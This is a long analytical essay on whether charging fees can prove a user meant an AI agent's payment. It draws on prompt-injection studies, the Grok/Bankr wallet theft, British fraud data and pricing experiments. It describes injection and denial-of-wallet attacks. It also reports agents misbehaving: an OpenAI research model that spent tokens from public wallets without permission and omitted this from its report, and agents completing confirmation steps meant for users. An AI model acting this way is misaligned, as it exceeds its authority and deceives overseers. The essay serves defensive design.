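Weng and colleagues built 320 such attacks, covering banking, travel and office work. Against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model, 28.8% succeeded. Their defence traces each detail of an action, such as the payee, to the text it came from. It then checks whether trustworthy text alone would support the action, and whether the action stays within what the user asked for. This cut the attacks' success rate to 3.8%, or 5.9% when the attackers knew how the defence worked. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks with the defence, compared with 92.5% without it. So checking why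 the agent is paying a particular account can stop most of these attacks, while a fee stops none of them if the agent pays it.

Some attackers only want to make the victim spend money, which security researchers call denial of wallet. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) examines this attack in agents that use tools. It cites Sajjad Khan's catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, though an overrun can easily happen without an attacker.

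In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text that a tool returns so that the agent kept calling it, in long, wordy exchanges, before getting the answer it needed. The attack raised the cost of a single query by up to 658 times. The agent still finished its task, so a user who looked only at the answer would see nothing wrong.

Instructions that users install themselves can do the same. Coding agents can load "skills", which are documents that explain how to do a type of job. *SkillBloat* (2026) describes poisoned skills that make the agent do far more work than necessary. The cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41. Capping the agent's output reduced the effect but sometimes prevented the agent from finishing the job.

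A cost gate would give such attackers another way to do damage. If the gate charged $2 per transfer, a planted instruction to pay the landlord in 100 instalments of $4 would cost the tenant $200 in fees, even though the landlord received the full rent. Deposits could be worse. If each transfer required a $222 deposit, two planted transfers of a penny would tie up $444 for a month, and a tenant with $450 in the bank could no longer pay the rent.

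### Payments that exist only in text

A gate also has to verify that somebody has paid. Freysa's winning message only offered a $100 contribution, but the model reacted as if the money were arriving. Similarly, if an assistant's model decides whether the user has paid a transfer fee, an attacker could get past the gate by planting an email that says the fee is already paid and quotes a convincing receipt number.

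An agent's own report of a payment isn't a safe substitute for the payment record. Chen and colleagues compared each agent's expense report with the payments that had gone through, and in ten runs an incorrect report was the main reason for failure. The gate's software therefore needs to look up the payment directly in the records of the bank or payment network.

Even a real payment can unlock a service too many times or too soon. Many agents pay for online services through x402, a protocol that attaches a payment to a web request. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes a live test in which a single payment of $0.001 bought hundreds of responses because the server didn't check whether it had already accepted that payment. Another attack exploits servers that deliver while the network could still reverse the payment.

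A well-designed gate would wait for the payment to settle and accept it only once, for the exact transfer it was meant to cover. But settlement shows only that money has left an account, not whether the tenant decided to pay or the assistant paid because of an email.

### The theft from Grok's wallet

In May 2026, an attacker used text to take cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000 and reconstructs the theft largely from posts on X.

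The wallet came from Bankr, a service whose bot makes transfers in response to posts. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever posts from the account controls the wallet. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. The reply contained an instruction to Bankr's bot to send three billion tokens, and the bot sent them. An earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's posts to prevent this, but the developers left that protection out when they rewrote the software.

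The attacker has since deleted the original post, so some details are uncertain. The theft itself isn't in doubt, because the bot announced the transfer and a Bankr developer confirmed that 80% of the money had come back. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) and the AI Incident Database both list the case. As in the rent example, a stranger's words led to a payment from someone else's wallet, but here the attacker addressed Grok directly, and no user had asked it to read anything.

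The attacker may also have paid for access. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Grok's wallet could use Bankr's transfer tools only after the attacker had given it a digital membership token. (CryptoSlate mentions a membership token that was in the wallet before the theft, but doesn't call it a gift.) If BeInCrypto's account is right and the token cost the attacker anything, the attacker paid to give the victim's wallet permission to make transfers, then used that permission.

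Bankr would have had to charge tens of thousands of dollars for membership to prevent this. Even the 20% of the money that hadn't been returned was worth $31,000 to $40,000, and few honest users would pay that to join. A limit on the size of transfers, or a list of approved recipients, could have stopped the theft without charging anyone.

### Keeping the cost out of the agent's reach

An agent given no money may still find some to spend. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes one case. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run it on a test network, which charges small fees in test tokens. The model had no funds and no permission to spend any. After failing to get free tokens, it wrote a program that checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public.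 It found one with enough tokens and used them.

The tokens were worth almost nothing, and the model considered that before deciding the spending was acceptable. But it left the payment out of its final report, and OpenAI didn't discover the payment until three months later. No attacker was involved. Like Zakaria's model on kernel.org, this one found a way around a cost that was blocking its task.

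An agent can also trigger a payment that it can't make itself. Grok didn't need the wallet's secret key, because its post was enough to trigger a transfer by Bankr's bot. A bank card saved with an online shop works similarly, as does an account that tops itself up when the balance is low. Requiring effort instead of money doesn't necessarily help either. In *I-HITL* (2026), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues found that agents with access to a user's mailbox had completed confirmation steps meant for the user.

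Payment is evidence that the user gave a command only if the agent can neither make the payment nor trigger it. Charging a separate account isn't enough if the agent can ask another program to draw on that account. Requiring the user to tap a card on a separate device might be enough, provided that the agent can't control the device.

The gate could instead charge the outsider, as Freysa did and as attention bonds would. That works only if the outsider has to pay before the agent reads the text, and from the outsider's own account. An email system could try to arrange this, but an agent browsing the web would have to refuse to read any page whose author hadn't paid, which would exclude most of the web.

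If the agent can't pay the cost itself, the size of the cost matters much less for keeping out injected commands. A thief who can't use the tenant's card can't charge any amount to it. The $2 fee would stop the planted transfer because paying it requires the tenant to do something the assistant can't. A free tap on the same device would stop the transfer equally well, unless the thief could persuade the tenant to tap.

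## People who are deceived into paying

Criminals often persuade account holders to transfer money to them. In Britain, this is usually called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. It needs no AI agent, so it is a useful test of the premise that whoever pays has understood the specific action. The real account holder approves the payment and bears the cost, so the only thing that can go wrong is what that person believes.

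### What the victims gave up

People and businesses in the UK lost £316 million in 138,345 cases of APP fraud in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses rose 22% from a year earlier, and cases rose 25%. The average loss was about £2,300, but a few very large thefts push that figure up. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 60% of 506 recent victims had lost less than £200. Even a £50 loss is many times the $2 fee in the rent example, and the victims paid willingly.

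Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) defines authorised push payment (APP) fraud as fraud in which the money either goes to somebody the payer didn't intend to pay or doesn't serve the purpose the payer intended. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, has figures for 2025 that allow a comparison.

| What the victim believed | Cases | Total lost | Average loss |
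|---|---|---|---|
| "I am buying something" (purchase scam) | 175,809 | £118.1m | £670 |
| "I am investing" (investment scam) | 14,893 | £221.5m | £14,900 |
| "I am helping someone I love" (romance scam) | 6,335 | £39.2m | £6,200 |
| "This fee will release a larger sum, or secure a holiday" (advance fee scam) | 24,080 | £58.4m | £2,400 |
| "I am paying my supplier, my boss, my bank or the police" (redirection scams) | 26,953 | £139.2m | £5,200 |

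The first four rows, where the purpose was false, account for about nine-tenths of the cases and three-quarters of the money. Many of these victims could have correctly read out the payee's name and the amount. They issued the command and wanted the result they expected, but they misunderstood what they were doing.

Paying repeatedly didn't necessarily make victims realise they were being deceived. Victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments each, often starting with small ones. A gate that treated payment as evidence that the payer understood would have accepted all of them.

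Effort is no more reliable than money as a signal of intent. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and then went to their bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. Going to a branch takes far more effort than typing a payee's name into a box, but a member of staff, not the customers, became suspicious and called the police.

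In an advance fee scam, the criminal exploits the victim's willingness to pay. The victim pays because they expect a larger sum in return, so a bigger promised prize can justify a bigger fee. The earlier fee inequality, in which a user pays if the fee is less than the benefit of using the agent, has the same problem. The relevant benefit is the one the user *believes* they will get, and a criminal can inflate it with an invented deadline or reward.

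Even a fee high enough to deter the user might not prevent the theft. Suppose the tenant believes a false message that the landlord has changed banks. If the fee is $10, the tenant avoids it by sending the thief $400 through the bank's app instead of the assistant.

### Whether bearing the loss makes people careful

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP fraud. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money within the UK by Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer system, or by CHAPS, which handles large same-day transfers. Victims have 13 months to claim, and firms must refund up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the refund equally. They may deduct up to £100 from a claim, and can refuse one if the customer wasn't careful enough, for instance if they ignored a relevant warning.

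By the end of March 2026, firms had returned 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). UK Finance's figure for 2025 is lower, at 61%, partly because it includes international payments and larger businesses.

The rule is an unintended, weak test of the third premise. If people check payments because they could lose money, the promise of a refund should make them careless. The regulator has seen no sign of that, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But only 23% of adults in the regulator's 2025 survey had heard of the rule, and a refund people don't know about can't make them careless. The rejection rate also depends on how strictly firms judge their customers.

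The rule seems to have changed firms' behaviour. Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned to evaluate it, found that the monthly value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The fall was largest at the firms that previously had the highest fraud rates. Firms had strengthened their controls, and many named the rule as an important reason. Frontier found no evidence that customers' behaviour had contributed to the fall.

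These results look inconsistent with UK Finance's, which show losses rising by 19% in 2025. Frontier dates each scam by when it happened, while UK Finance dates it by when a firm closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take a long time to realise they have been deceived. UK Finance replied that dating scams by transaction alone gives an incomplete picture. Frontier draws no conclusion about slow-moving scams. It also had no comparison group, because the rule applied to every firm at once.

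Before the rule, victims bore about 46% of the losses, but that didn't stop them from paying. Fraud fell after more of the losses shifted to institutions that could look for suspicious accounts and payments. A cost gate may work better by giving a capable party a reason to investigate than by treating payment as proof that the payer already has.

### Several signatures on a false screen

Victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud usually see accurate payment details but believe a false story about the payment. In the Bybit theft of February 2025, the details on the screen were also false.

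Thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that would release it only after several authorised people had signed. Bybit prepared its transactions on a website run by another company, Safe. The thieves compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the website's code. When Bybit started a routine transfer between two of its own wallets, the signers saw the transfer they expected, but they were signing an instruction that replaced the software controlling the wallet. Once enough of them had signed, the thieves could empty it.

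Bybit's signatures were tied to one exact transaction, like Alice's approvals in the safer version of Dongol's model, and that transaction ran. But the signers had read a description of a different transaction. Their signing devices could have given them a second view, but displayed the transaction in a form that was hard to interpret.

Additional signers added less protection than one might expect, because they all relied on the same website. A fee would have had the same weakness, since each signer thought they were moving company money between company wallets and would presumably have paid any ordinary charge to do so.

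### Tying approval to a payee and an amount

One reply is that these failures come from approving the wrong thing, so the gate should show the payer exactly what the payment will do and accept the approval only for that. European law has required a version of this for remote electronic payments since September 2019. Under its "dynamic linking" rule, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the bank must generate an authentication code that is specific to both and stops working if either changes. The bank must also protect the displayed information against tampering.

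The rule suits payments because an amount and a payee describe most of what a payment does. Bybit's signers needed to know that they were replacing a wallet's software, and an amount and a payee would not have shown that. Many of an agent's actions are also hard to describe so briefly. A script that deletes files, or a change to who can read a folder, may not fit into two lines that a user can check.

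Evidence suggests that stronger authentication has helped prevent payments that account holders never approved. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it, especially for card payments. For remote payments, strong authentication requires two separate proofs of identity as well as dynamic linking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the payee and the amount.

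Britain kept a similar rule after leaving the EU. According to UK Finance, British losses from unauthorised transfers through online, mobile and telephone banking fell from £197.3 million in 2020 to £104.4 million in 2025, though banks also changed many other defences in those years. Losses to APP fraud rose from £420.7 million to £576.4 million over the same period. We would expect this pattern if some criminals found approval too hard to forge and began obtaining it by deception, but the totals can't prove that they did.

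Dynamic linking also doesn't establish whose account the payer has entered. If a thief emails the tenant a false account number for the landlord, the bank can still bind the approval to that number. Britain addresses this with Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. The check happens when the payer adds a payee or changes a payee's details, and it shows the payer whether the names match, nearly match or don't match.

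The country's six largest banking groups had widely introduced the check by July 2020. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) reports that the clearest improvement was in accidents. Payments misdirected because of an incorrect account number fell as a share of all payments, by both number and value.

The effect on fraud was harder to measure. Scams that a name check can catch continued to increase during 2020, when the pandemic was also changing how people paid. But between the third and fourth quarters, fewer of these scams went to accounts at firms with the check and more went to accounts at firms without it. Criminals seem to have avoided accounts whose names a victim could verify. The check therefore worked at the firms that had it, but part of the drop there was theft moving to other firms. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage*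 (2022) still described only "some evidence" that the check had curbed the growth of certain scams.

Criminals now have much less room to avoid the name check. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that the check covers more than 99% of Faster Payments, with over two million checks a day. In 2025, losses from the four kinds of redirection scam, the kinds a name check can affect, were the lowest since the series began in 2020. Purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. UK Finance attributes the fall to the industry's prevention work and customer education in general, of which the name check is one part.

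A warning helps only if the payer acts on it. Criminals told victims in advance to expect a mismatch, often claiming that the bank had opened a new "safe account" to protect the victim's money and that the account was too new for the name to match. Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings* reports that 8% of people in a YouGov survey of just over 2,000 for Lloyds Bank admitted to going ahead without any further check after a mismatch. Other victims saw a correct match and still lost their money, because the criminal had directed them to an account in the name they were expecting. A match confirms the name on an account, but not whether the account holder is, for example, really a landlord.

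### When the agent passes on the lie

The previous section suggested a gate that the assistant can't open, such as a card reader on a separate device. Such a gate prevents a planted email from spending the tenant's money directly, but the email can still change what the assistant tells the tenant.

Suppose the thief's email claims that the landlord has moved to a new bank, and the assistant treats the claim as true. It tells the tenant that the rent is due and that the landlord has a new account, and asks the tenant to approve $400. The tenant reads the account number and the amount on the separate device, pays the $2 and taps to approve. The thief gets the $400 even though the right person paid the $2, the assistant didn't use the card, and the approval covered exactly the transfer that took place.

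If the bank finds that the name on the account doesn't match, the assistant may also explain the mismatch, perhaps by saying that the landlord now collects rent through a letting company. The criminals in the British cases had to win each victim's trust before they could persuade them to ignore a warning, but here the thief can rely on the trust the tenant already has in the assistant.

Something close to this has happened in online shopping. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, describes how fraudsters exploited the collapse of the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley. The company went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner took down its website. Fraudsters then put up imitations of the site to target customers who were still looking for it. According to a June report by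 Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, ChatGPT suggested some of the imitations to people who asked it for help with shopping. RUSI does not say how many people lost money this way, but anyone who followed such a recommendation would have chosen the shop, seen the price and had good reason to pay a small fee to complete the order.

RUSI also gives a hypothetical example in which no person approves the payment. A small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000, and hidden text in one invoice gets the agent to use a criminal's bank details. This is hard to classify under British law. The owner agreed in advance to let the agent pay invoices, so a bank could argue that the payment was authorised and the rules for unauthorised payments don't apply. But the refund rule for APP fraud covers deceived consumers, and here the criminal deceived software.

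A cost gate that required the owner's own card might settle part of that question, because an owner who saw and approved the payment would be the person deceived. That is much closer to ordinary APP fraud. The fee would make the payment look more clearly authorised, but the bank details would still be wrong.

The gate's usefulness depends on whether the user knows anything that the agent doesn't. Suppose nine in ten messages about a landlord's new bank account are genuine, so the odds that a message is genuine are 9 to 1. If tenants who rely on the assistant's summary pay the fee for 90% of the genuine changes and 85% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and a payment raises the odds only to 9.5 to 1. Suppose instead that the tenant phones the landlord on a number from the lease, and that such a call confirms 95% of genuine changes and 1% of false ones. The ratio is then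 95, and a confirmation raises the odds to 855 to 1. The call helps because the landlord knows whether the change is genuine. Rereading the assistant's summary for an hour would take more effort than the call but tell the tenant less.

A better approval screen could supply some of that outside knowledge. The defence by Weng and colleagues traces each detail of a payment to the text it came from. The screen could use the same record to show the tenant that the account number comes from an email that arrived this morning and differs from the one used for the last 24 payments. Ordinary software would have to produce this notice from the payment history, because the email might cause the assistant to omit the notice or explain the change away. The notice would be equally useful if approval were free.

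In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a person can know what they are doing under one description and not under another. Someone sawing a plank may not know that it is Smith's plank. Similarly, a paid fee shows that somebody accepted a loss, and a fee carefully bound to a specific transfer shows that they accepted it to send $400 to a particular account. It doesn't show whether they thought the transfer was rent, an investment or a way to rescue their money from fraud. A tenant deceived into paying a thief means to pay the rent, and would truthfully confirm that if the assistant asked again.

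## Mistaken commands and whether a price makes people check

A tenant can send the rent to the wrong person by mistake, with no thief involved. In such cases, a cost gate can help only by stopping the user from going ahead, and whether a price would do that depends on what went wrong.

### Slips, wrong beliefs and misreadings

In a slip, the user knows the right choice but accidentally makes another. For example, a tenant knows which of two Novaks is the landlord but taps the other, a plumber, in the contact list. A $2 charge is the same for both Novaks, so it helps the tenant catch the slip only if it makes them read the name again.

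A mistaken command is harder to catch when it comes from a wrong belief. A tenant who has forgotten paying the rent on Monday can read a second payment request three times and find the right landlord, account and amount. Charging for the request might make some people check their bank statement first, but a tenant who is sure the rent is due has no reason to. Showing the missing fact would help, for example by putting the date of the last payment on the screen.

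An agent that misreads a command does something the user didn't ask for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. One user told the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent started deleting branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

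Asking the user to pay can expose some misreadings. If the tenant asked the assistant to get the $400 ready and then sees a charge for sending it, they learn that the assistant is about to send it. But a free question, "Send $400 now?", would show the same thing. A charge wouldn't alert the user who wanted a job cancelled, because that user expects a cancellation and would notice that it's the wrong job only by reading its name.

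A price could still deter people from giving commands they don't much want, or make them look more closely at the commands they do want. Development economists have tested the first idea directly and something close to the second.

### What a price reveals about wanting

Health charities have long argued over whether to charge poor families for products such as water disinfectant. Supporters of charging think people waste what they get for free. A price might reduce waste by putting off households that wouldn't use the product, or it might make buyers use it more because they have paid for it, which economists call a sunk-cost effect.

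*Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, 2007) separates the two. In Lusaka, Zambia, sellers went door to door and offered about 1,000 households a bottle of Clorin, a bleach solution that makes water safe to drink. Each household was offered a random price between 300 and 800 kwacha (800 was about 25 cents). Anyone who agreed to buy then opened a sealed envelope containing a random surprise discount. The discounts were set so that 40% of households would pay nothing. Households that agreed to the same price could therefore pay different amounts, and households that agreed to different prices could pay the same amount. About two weeks later, surveyors returned to ask about Clorin and test each household's water for chlorine.

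Nearly 80% of households bought Clorin at 300 kwacha, and about half bought it at 800. Each extra 100 kwacha in the offer price lowered the share of households that bought it by about 7 percentage points and raised the share of buyers who put it in their drinking water by 3 to 4 points. Willingness to pay also seemed to predict use better than a set of household characteristics that included wealth and schooling. The amount that buyers finally paid made no consistent difference to use.

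Agreeing to a price therefore gave some information about whether a household wanted the product, which supports part of the case for a cost gate. That information doesn't help catch a payment to the wrong Novak, since the tenant wants the rent paid either way. Paying more also didn't make buyers more diligent. But the discount came after the decision to buy, so the experiment didn't test whether a price makes people think harder before they agree. Some of the households that refused the higher offers may have thought harder because of the price.

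The higher prices also deterred some households that would have used Clorin. Overall use fell as the price rose, according to *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.

### Wanting something and being able to pay

That loss was much worse in Kenya, where Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, studied bed nets that protect pregnant women and their babies from malaria. They randomly assigned 16 of 20 prenatal clinics to offer nets free or for 10, 20 or 40 Kenyan shillings. The other four offered no nets through the programme. The highest price, 40 shillings (about 60 cents), was a tenth of what a net cost.

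When nets were free, 99% of the women took one, and at 40 shillings the share was 58 percentage points lower. Researchers later visited a sample of the women at home to see whether the nets were hanging. Those who had paid were no more likely to be using them than those who hadn't. A surprise lottery for further discounts, similar to the envelopes in Zambia, also gave no sign that paying more led to more use. The price didn't direct nets to the women who needed them most either. Anaemia is a common sign of malaria in pregnancy, and buyers were no more anaemic than other patients.

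So few women bought nets at the higher prices that the estimates of net use are imprecise. But the drop in demand is clear, and J-PAL's *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?* notes that women who would have gone without a net if charged for it used their nets at very high rates when they got them free.

Cohen and Dupas suspect that many women couldn't pay because they had no savings and couldn't borrow. A later Kenyan experiment fits that explanation. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports that about 30% of households bought a net at 100 shillings, and that demand fell less with price than in similar studies. It suggests that price mattered less because households had three months to use their vouchers and could save up.

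Willingness to pay therefore reflects both how much people want something and how much money they have. Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that buyers at higher prices were richer, but they had chosen a cheap product partly to avoid this problem. The highest price was about a thousandth of an average urban household's monthly income.

A cost gate would run into the same confusion, because willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as intent. A tenant with $3 left after rent may refuse a $2 charge on the rent payment that keeps them housed, while a wealthy user pays it for an order they hardly care about. The gate's operator could then wrongly conclude that the tenant hadn't meant the command, when the tenant was only short of money.

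### Asking for effort instead

Requiring time and effort instead of money looks fairer, since everybody has the same number of hours in a day. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (*Self-Targeting*, 2016) tried this with a cash programme for the poorest families in Indonesia. In 200 villages, the government visited likely candidates at home and enrolled those who passed a test based on their possessions. In another 200, families had to travel to a registration site, queue and take the same test there.

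In an earlier draft, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) put the average cost of applying at about $1.70 in money and time. The programme paid an average of $130 a year for six years. Even so, this small cost changed who ended up with the money. Recipients in the villages where people had to apply consumed 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages, which means they were considerably poorer. The very poorest families were also twice as likely to receive the money, partly because the government's home visits missed some of them. (Only about 60% of the very poorest applied, so effort kept some of the right people out too.)

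Requiring more effort did not sort people better in the experiment. Alatas and colleagues also varied the distance to the registration site, and a longer journey reduced applications from rich and poor about equally. Simulations with their model suggest that the small initial effort worked because better-off families expected to fail the test on their possessions, so even a short trip wasn't worth it for them. The sorting came from combining that effort with a decent check afterwards.

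This result is fairly encouraging for keeping out attackers, who know they would fail an honest review, but much less so for preventing mistakes. A better-off family in Indonesia knew roughly whether it would qualify, but a tenant who has tapped the wrong name expects to pass any check and will willingly make the trip.

The draft also explains why requiring effort can affect rich and poor people differently. Richer people's time is worth more, which should deter them, but they may also have faster transport, and the same bus fare is a bigger burden for a poor family. Similarly, a minute of typing is more of a nuisance for an agent's user on a cracked phone than for one at a desk.

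### What repetition does to attention

A price can catch slips only if it makes people check their commands. Research on computer warnings suggests that this effect may fade, because people become habituated to warnings and respond less each time one appears.

People quickly become habituated to warnings. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a brain-scanning study in which activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings much less by the end. The decline was considerably smaller for warnings that kept changing their appearance.

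Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier post. Most of the commands were presumably safe, so the high approval rate isn't alarming in itself. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, but they do show that users will push back on a request with no price attached when it seems worth reading.

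Anthropic also commissioned a direct test, in which a research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

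The testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at risk, although they knew that somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain a fall from 17% to 5% within a single session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for an approval. If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval is about 1.12 times as likely when the command is safe. It would raise odds of 99 to 1 that a command is safe to 111 to 1. After 50 requests, people approve 95% of dangerous commands, so an approval raises the same odds only to 101 to 1 and gives the agent almost no evidence that the command is safe.

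Many users had stopped answering permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules to approve certain commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

### Would a charge wear off too?

No published experiment appears to have charged people repeatedly for approving actions and measured whether they kept checking. Related evidence is mixed.

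*The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how habituation spreads. People who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings, even though they could consciously tell the two apart. The effect was weaker for warnings that looked different or required a different response. If the tenant accepts a charge by pressing the usual blue button, they will probably be as careless with it as they already are with other prompts that use the button. Tapping a bank card on a reader might stay noticeable for longer.

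Unlike clicks, fees add up, so a bookkeeper who pays a fee for every invoice will notice the total at the end of the month. But that total comes weeks after the wrong payment went out, and it only gives the bookkeeper a reason to use the agent less. It doesn't help them see that invoice 214 has the wrong account number.

Repeated payments didn't alert the victims of romance scams either. If users could set the gate to pay its charges automatically, many surely would, just as they wrote rules to approve commands, and they would then stop noticing the charges.

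Anthropic's test could be adapted to settle this. Testers would approve a long series of payments from their own earnings, and one payment late in the series would go to the wrong account. Some groups would face no charge, while others would be charged 10 cents or $2. If the groups that were charged caught no more of these errors than the groups that weren't, the case for using a price to make people check would be very weak.

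Asking users for approval less often might do more good. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent that tracks which information it can trust and plans its work to need fewer approvals. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving each job. On one benchmark, the agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier secure design. The researchers assumed that users would approve the remaining requests and didn't test whether users read them more carefully. A charge for every action would conflict with this approach, because the user in the email example would pay ten times for one decision.

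### Undoing, waiting and retyping

Other kinds of friction address mistakes more directly than a price does. One is making the user type the name of the person or thing affected, as some software does before deleting a project. Other designs also force users to pay attention. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2016) tested security dialogs that temporarily blocked a risky choice to direct people to the information they needed.

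How much retyping helps depends on where the name comes from. If the screen shows "P. Novak Plumbing" and the tenant copies it, the tenant has at least had to look at every letter. It's better to hide the name and have the tenant type who the money is for. If the tenant types "landlord", the software compares that with the payee and detects the mistake, even if the tenant is barely paying attention. A $2 payment can't do this because it gives the software nothing to compare with the payee. Retyping doesn't help a tenant who has forgotten Monday's payment, because that tenant would type the landlord's name correctly.

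Undo handles that case better. People often discover a mistake soon after making it, when the landlord mentions a second payment or the bank balance looks too low. An undo button places no burden on users whose commands were right, and it works for slips, wrong beliefs and misreadings alike, provided that somebody notices in time. It works well for a deleted file, which can stay in a recycling bin for a month. Unfortunately, the actions that most need protection are hard to undo, such as sending an email that a stranger has already read.

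A delay gives the user time to cancel such actions before they take effect. If the $400 leaves tomorrow morning, the tenant has an evening to remember Monday. The delay helps only if something reminds the tenant during the wait, and it also holds up every correct payment. If rent is due tonight, waiting could be worse for the tenant than paying $2.

### What a charge would have to catch

Any precaution imposes its cost on every command, right or wrong, and earns something back only on the wrong ones. Suppose a share *e* of commands are mistaken, each mistake costs *L* on average, and the precaution catches a share *c* of them. If it costs *k* per command, it pays for itself when

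*c* × *e* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose the bookkeeper has 300 invoices a month and one payment in 100 is wrong. Most people return money that isn't theirs, so the average mistake might cost $100 in lost money and trouble, for a total of $300 a month. Time is worth $36 an hour, or a cent a second.

| Precaution on each payment | Cost per month | Share of mistakes it must catch |
|---|---|---|
| A one-second click | $3 | 1% |
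| Ten seconds of reading | $30 | 10% |
| A 50-cent fee | $150 | 50% |
| A $2 fee | $600 | 200% |

The $2 fee costs more than it saves even if it catches every mistake. The 50-cent fee would have to catch half of them to break even, and only the mistakes that a free question would have missed should count as its benefit.

Reading is a closer call. If the bookkeeper caught mistakes as often as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, ten seconds of reading would save $51 a month for $30 of time. At the rate the testers reached after 50 requests, it would save only $15. A bookkeeper who has reached that stage is probably clicking within a second, though, and a click that costs $3 a month and saves $15 is still worth having. (Invoices aren't coding commands, so the rates are only a guide.)

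The gate could charge only for payments that look odd, such as the first one to a new account or a second one for the same amount in the same month. Suppose that ten of the 300 payments look odd and that two of the three mistakes are among them. Charging $2 for each costs $20, and catching a tenth of those mistakes would cover that cost. But the hard part is picking out the ten payments, and ordinary software that has already done this could also show the bookkeeper what is odd about them, free of charge.

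A fee seems easier to justify on large payments, but a small one probably won't make the sender check more carefully. If a company sends transfers of $50,000, and one in 1,000 goes wrong at an average loss of $10,000, the expected loss is $10 per transfer. A $2 fee would break even if it caught an extra fifth of the mistakes, but someone about to send $50,000 is unlikely to look harder because of $2. A $50 fee might get their attention, but it's five times the expected loss. A five-minute check by a colleague costs $3 at the bookkeeper's rate, and the colleague may remember that the supplier's account is at a different bank.

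## What cost adds to signed approvals, spending limits and delays

A cost gate is arguably either unnecessary or useless. If the tenant can approve transfers on a device the assistant can't use, a free tap already shows who gave the order. Without such a device, the assistant can probably pay the $2 as easily as it can make the transfer.

The argument has some gaps. Most devices are neither fully trustworthy nor worthless, a price might make people pay attention, and some people who write to an assistant are strangers.

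### Imperfect devices

Many people's assistants run on the same phone that receives their bank's codes, and Breckenridge and colleagues found agents completing confirmation steps through the user's mailbox. Suppose 98% of genuine transfers get a tap on the tenant's device, but only 2% of planted ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 49, so a tap raises the odds that a transfer is genuine from 99:1 to 4,851:1.

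Adding a $2 fee on the same device would stop none of the planted transfers that got a tap. A thief whose software can fake the tap can presumably fake the payment too, and a tenant who has been fooled into tapping will also pay. If the fee makes one genuine user in ten give up, the odds that a tapped transfer is genuine fall to about 4,366 to 1.

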